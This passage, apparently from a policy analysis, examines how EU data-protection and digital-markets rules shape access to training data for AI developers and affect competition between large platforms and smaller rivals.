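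More and more websites also restrict AI developers' access. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined the sources of C4, a large collection of web text. Within a year, websites' robots.txt files had barred AI crawlers from about 5% of that text, and from 28% of the text from the most important and best-maintained sources. If developers also obeyed websites' terms of service, they would lose 45% of C4.

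AI developers can also pay for posts. Before its stock-market listing in 2024, the discussion site Reddit told investors that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Large developers can afford such prices, but start-ups and universities usually cannot.

A licence also does not solve the data-protection problem, because it gives the buyer the platform's permission but not that of the people who wrote the posts. The buyer needs its own legal basis for training, and the platform needs one for handing over the posts. The objection in the Dutch tennis case, that the federation could have asked its members first, could apply equally to a platform that sells its users' posts.

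The third possibility depends on users. Under Article 6(9) of the DMA, a gatekeeper must let users transfer their data to another company continuously, in real time and free of charge. According to the draft guidelines, the duty covers data that users provide or generate by using the service. It can also cover data about other people, and the gatekeeper may not make a transfer depend on how the recipient plans to use the data.

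A European developer could invite people to donate their Facebook history for training. If 1% of Meta's 274 million users in the EU agreed, the developer would have data from about 2.7 million people. That could be very useful for training a model in a German dialect, but persuading so many people would take a major campaign. Meta, by contrast, can use the posts of everyone who does not object. The developer would also need a legal basis for processing what the donated files reveal about friends and relatives.

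The DMA does require one gatekeeper to share data in bulk: under Article 6(11), Google must give rival search engines anonymised data on what people search for and click on. Google shared only queries that at least 30 signed-in users had entered within 13 months, and companies that wanted the data estimated that only 1% or 2% of it was useful. Google replied that it knew of no way to anonymise the data reliably and still achieve the rule's aim.

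The Commission then proposed more detailed measures. In a May letter to the Commission, Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, stressed that the GDPR still applies to personal data in the search records, for example when someone searches for another person by name. The EDPB also warned that the proposed measures might not achieve anonymisation in other situations. Posts would be harder to anonymise than searches, because people often describe their lives in them in their own words. A similar duty for social networks would either remove much of what makes posts useful or spread personal data to more companies.

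### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

The limits held some platforms back until Meta and LinkedIn resumed using Europeans' data in 2025. Bloomberg Law describes 2024 as the year European regulators stopped American platforms from training on this data. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google could keep selling products that, according to Meta, they had already trained on Europeans' data.

Companies also delayed products or withheld them from the European Union:

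- Google postponed Bard, its first chatbot, in June 2023 after the DPC said it had not received enough information about data protection. Google launched it in the EU a month later and has since renamed it Gemini.
- Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, at least nine months later than the United States.
- In July 2024 Meta told the news site Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, because European regulation was unpredictable. The use policy for Llama 3.2, published that September, denied rights to those models to individuals living in the EU and companies based there. The policy for Llama 4, of April 2025, kept the exclusion. People in the EU could still use other companies' products that contained the models.

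The delays to the two chatbots harmed Google and Meta more than their rivals, because Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime. But when Meta withheld its Llama models, European companies that wanted to build products on a free model lost one of their options, and those that could not pay for an alternative probably suffered most.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to data protection. Meta had an interest in showing European politicians that regulation has drawbacks, and it could have released models trained without European posts, as it had done with its image models. Meta launched Meta AI in the EU before it began training on Europeans' posts, so a ban on using those posts does not in itself keep a product out of Europe.

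### What happened to competition after the GDPR

Most of the economic evidence on how the GDPR affected competition concerns websites and apps. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. Because they were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook accounting for most of the increase. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising.

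In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps left the store because of the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the drop in new apps also reduced the number of potential competitors.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less data processing. The researchers estimated that the GDPR had an effect similar to a 20% rise in the cost of data.

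These studies support the view that strict rules on personal data can help the largest companies, but none of them examined AI training. Websites could easily switch from a small advertising company to Google, and did so partly because Google seemed safer. AI developers can't replace scraped posts with Facebook's in the same way, because Meta does not have to sell them. The parallel is closer for compliance costs, because assessing billions of posts, notifying users and answering a regulator's questions for months require lawyers and engineers whom Meta already employs and a start-up would have to hire.

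For public text, the evidence on balance suggests that the current limits protect large platforms. The limits delayed Meta by about a year, but it can now train on the posts of every adult in the EU who has not objected. Companies that scrape posts have a weaker legal position, and those that buy them have to pay. This protection may matter little in German or French, because nobody has shown that a model needs Facebook posts to write either language well. It could matter more in languages with fewer speakers. If platforms had to ask for consent, the gap would be narrower, because a rival could ask the same users for consent and get their posts through the DMA's transfer right.

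### Conversations with AI assistants

A company that runs an assistant also has people's conversations with it, which scrapers cannot collect because they are not public. In the Cologne case, these conversations were called "flywheel data". The term refers to a cycle in which people use the assistant, the company trains on their conversations, and the improved assistant attracts more people.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, gives an idea of how much such conversations can improve a model. The researchers used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put questions to two unnamed chatbots and choose the better answer. They further trained copies of the same model on different mixtures of data. On a test built from similar questions, a copy trained without any Arena conversations won 23.5% of comparisons, while a copy trained on a mixture with 70%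 Arena conversations won 49.9%. This large gain is on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, and a model can get better at those without becoming more knowledgeable in general. The gain still matters to a company that sells an assistant, because most of an assistant's job is answering the questions people actually ask.

Companies other than social networks also have this advantage. OpenAI has no comparable archive of old posts, but it has had ChatGPT's users since 2022. Meta can offer its assistant to people who already use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, so it can collect conversations much faster than a new company can.

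The limits on using chatbot conversations are fairly weak for Meta, since it offers users no way to object. A rival would find it very difficult to buy such conversations, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, and a company that sold these records could hardly claim that its users had expected it. The limits therefore currently protect companies that already have many users.

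For private messages between people, the limits work against the large platforms. The companies that run the largest email and messaging services are well placed to offer AI agents with access to years of correspondence, but the commitments the DPC announced in December 2026 prevent the companies they cover from training on messages obtained through those agents. A small developer loses the same opportunity but would have had far fewer inboxes to train on.
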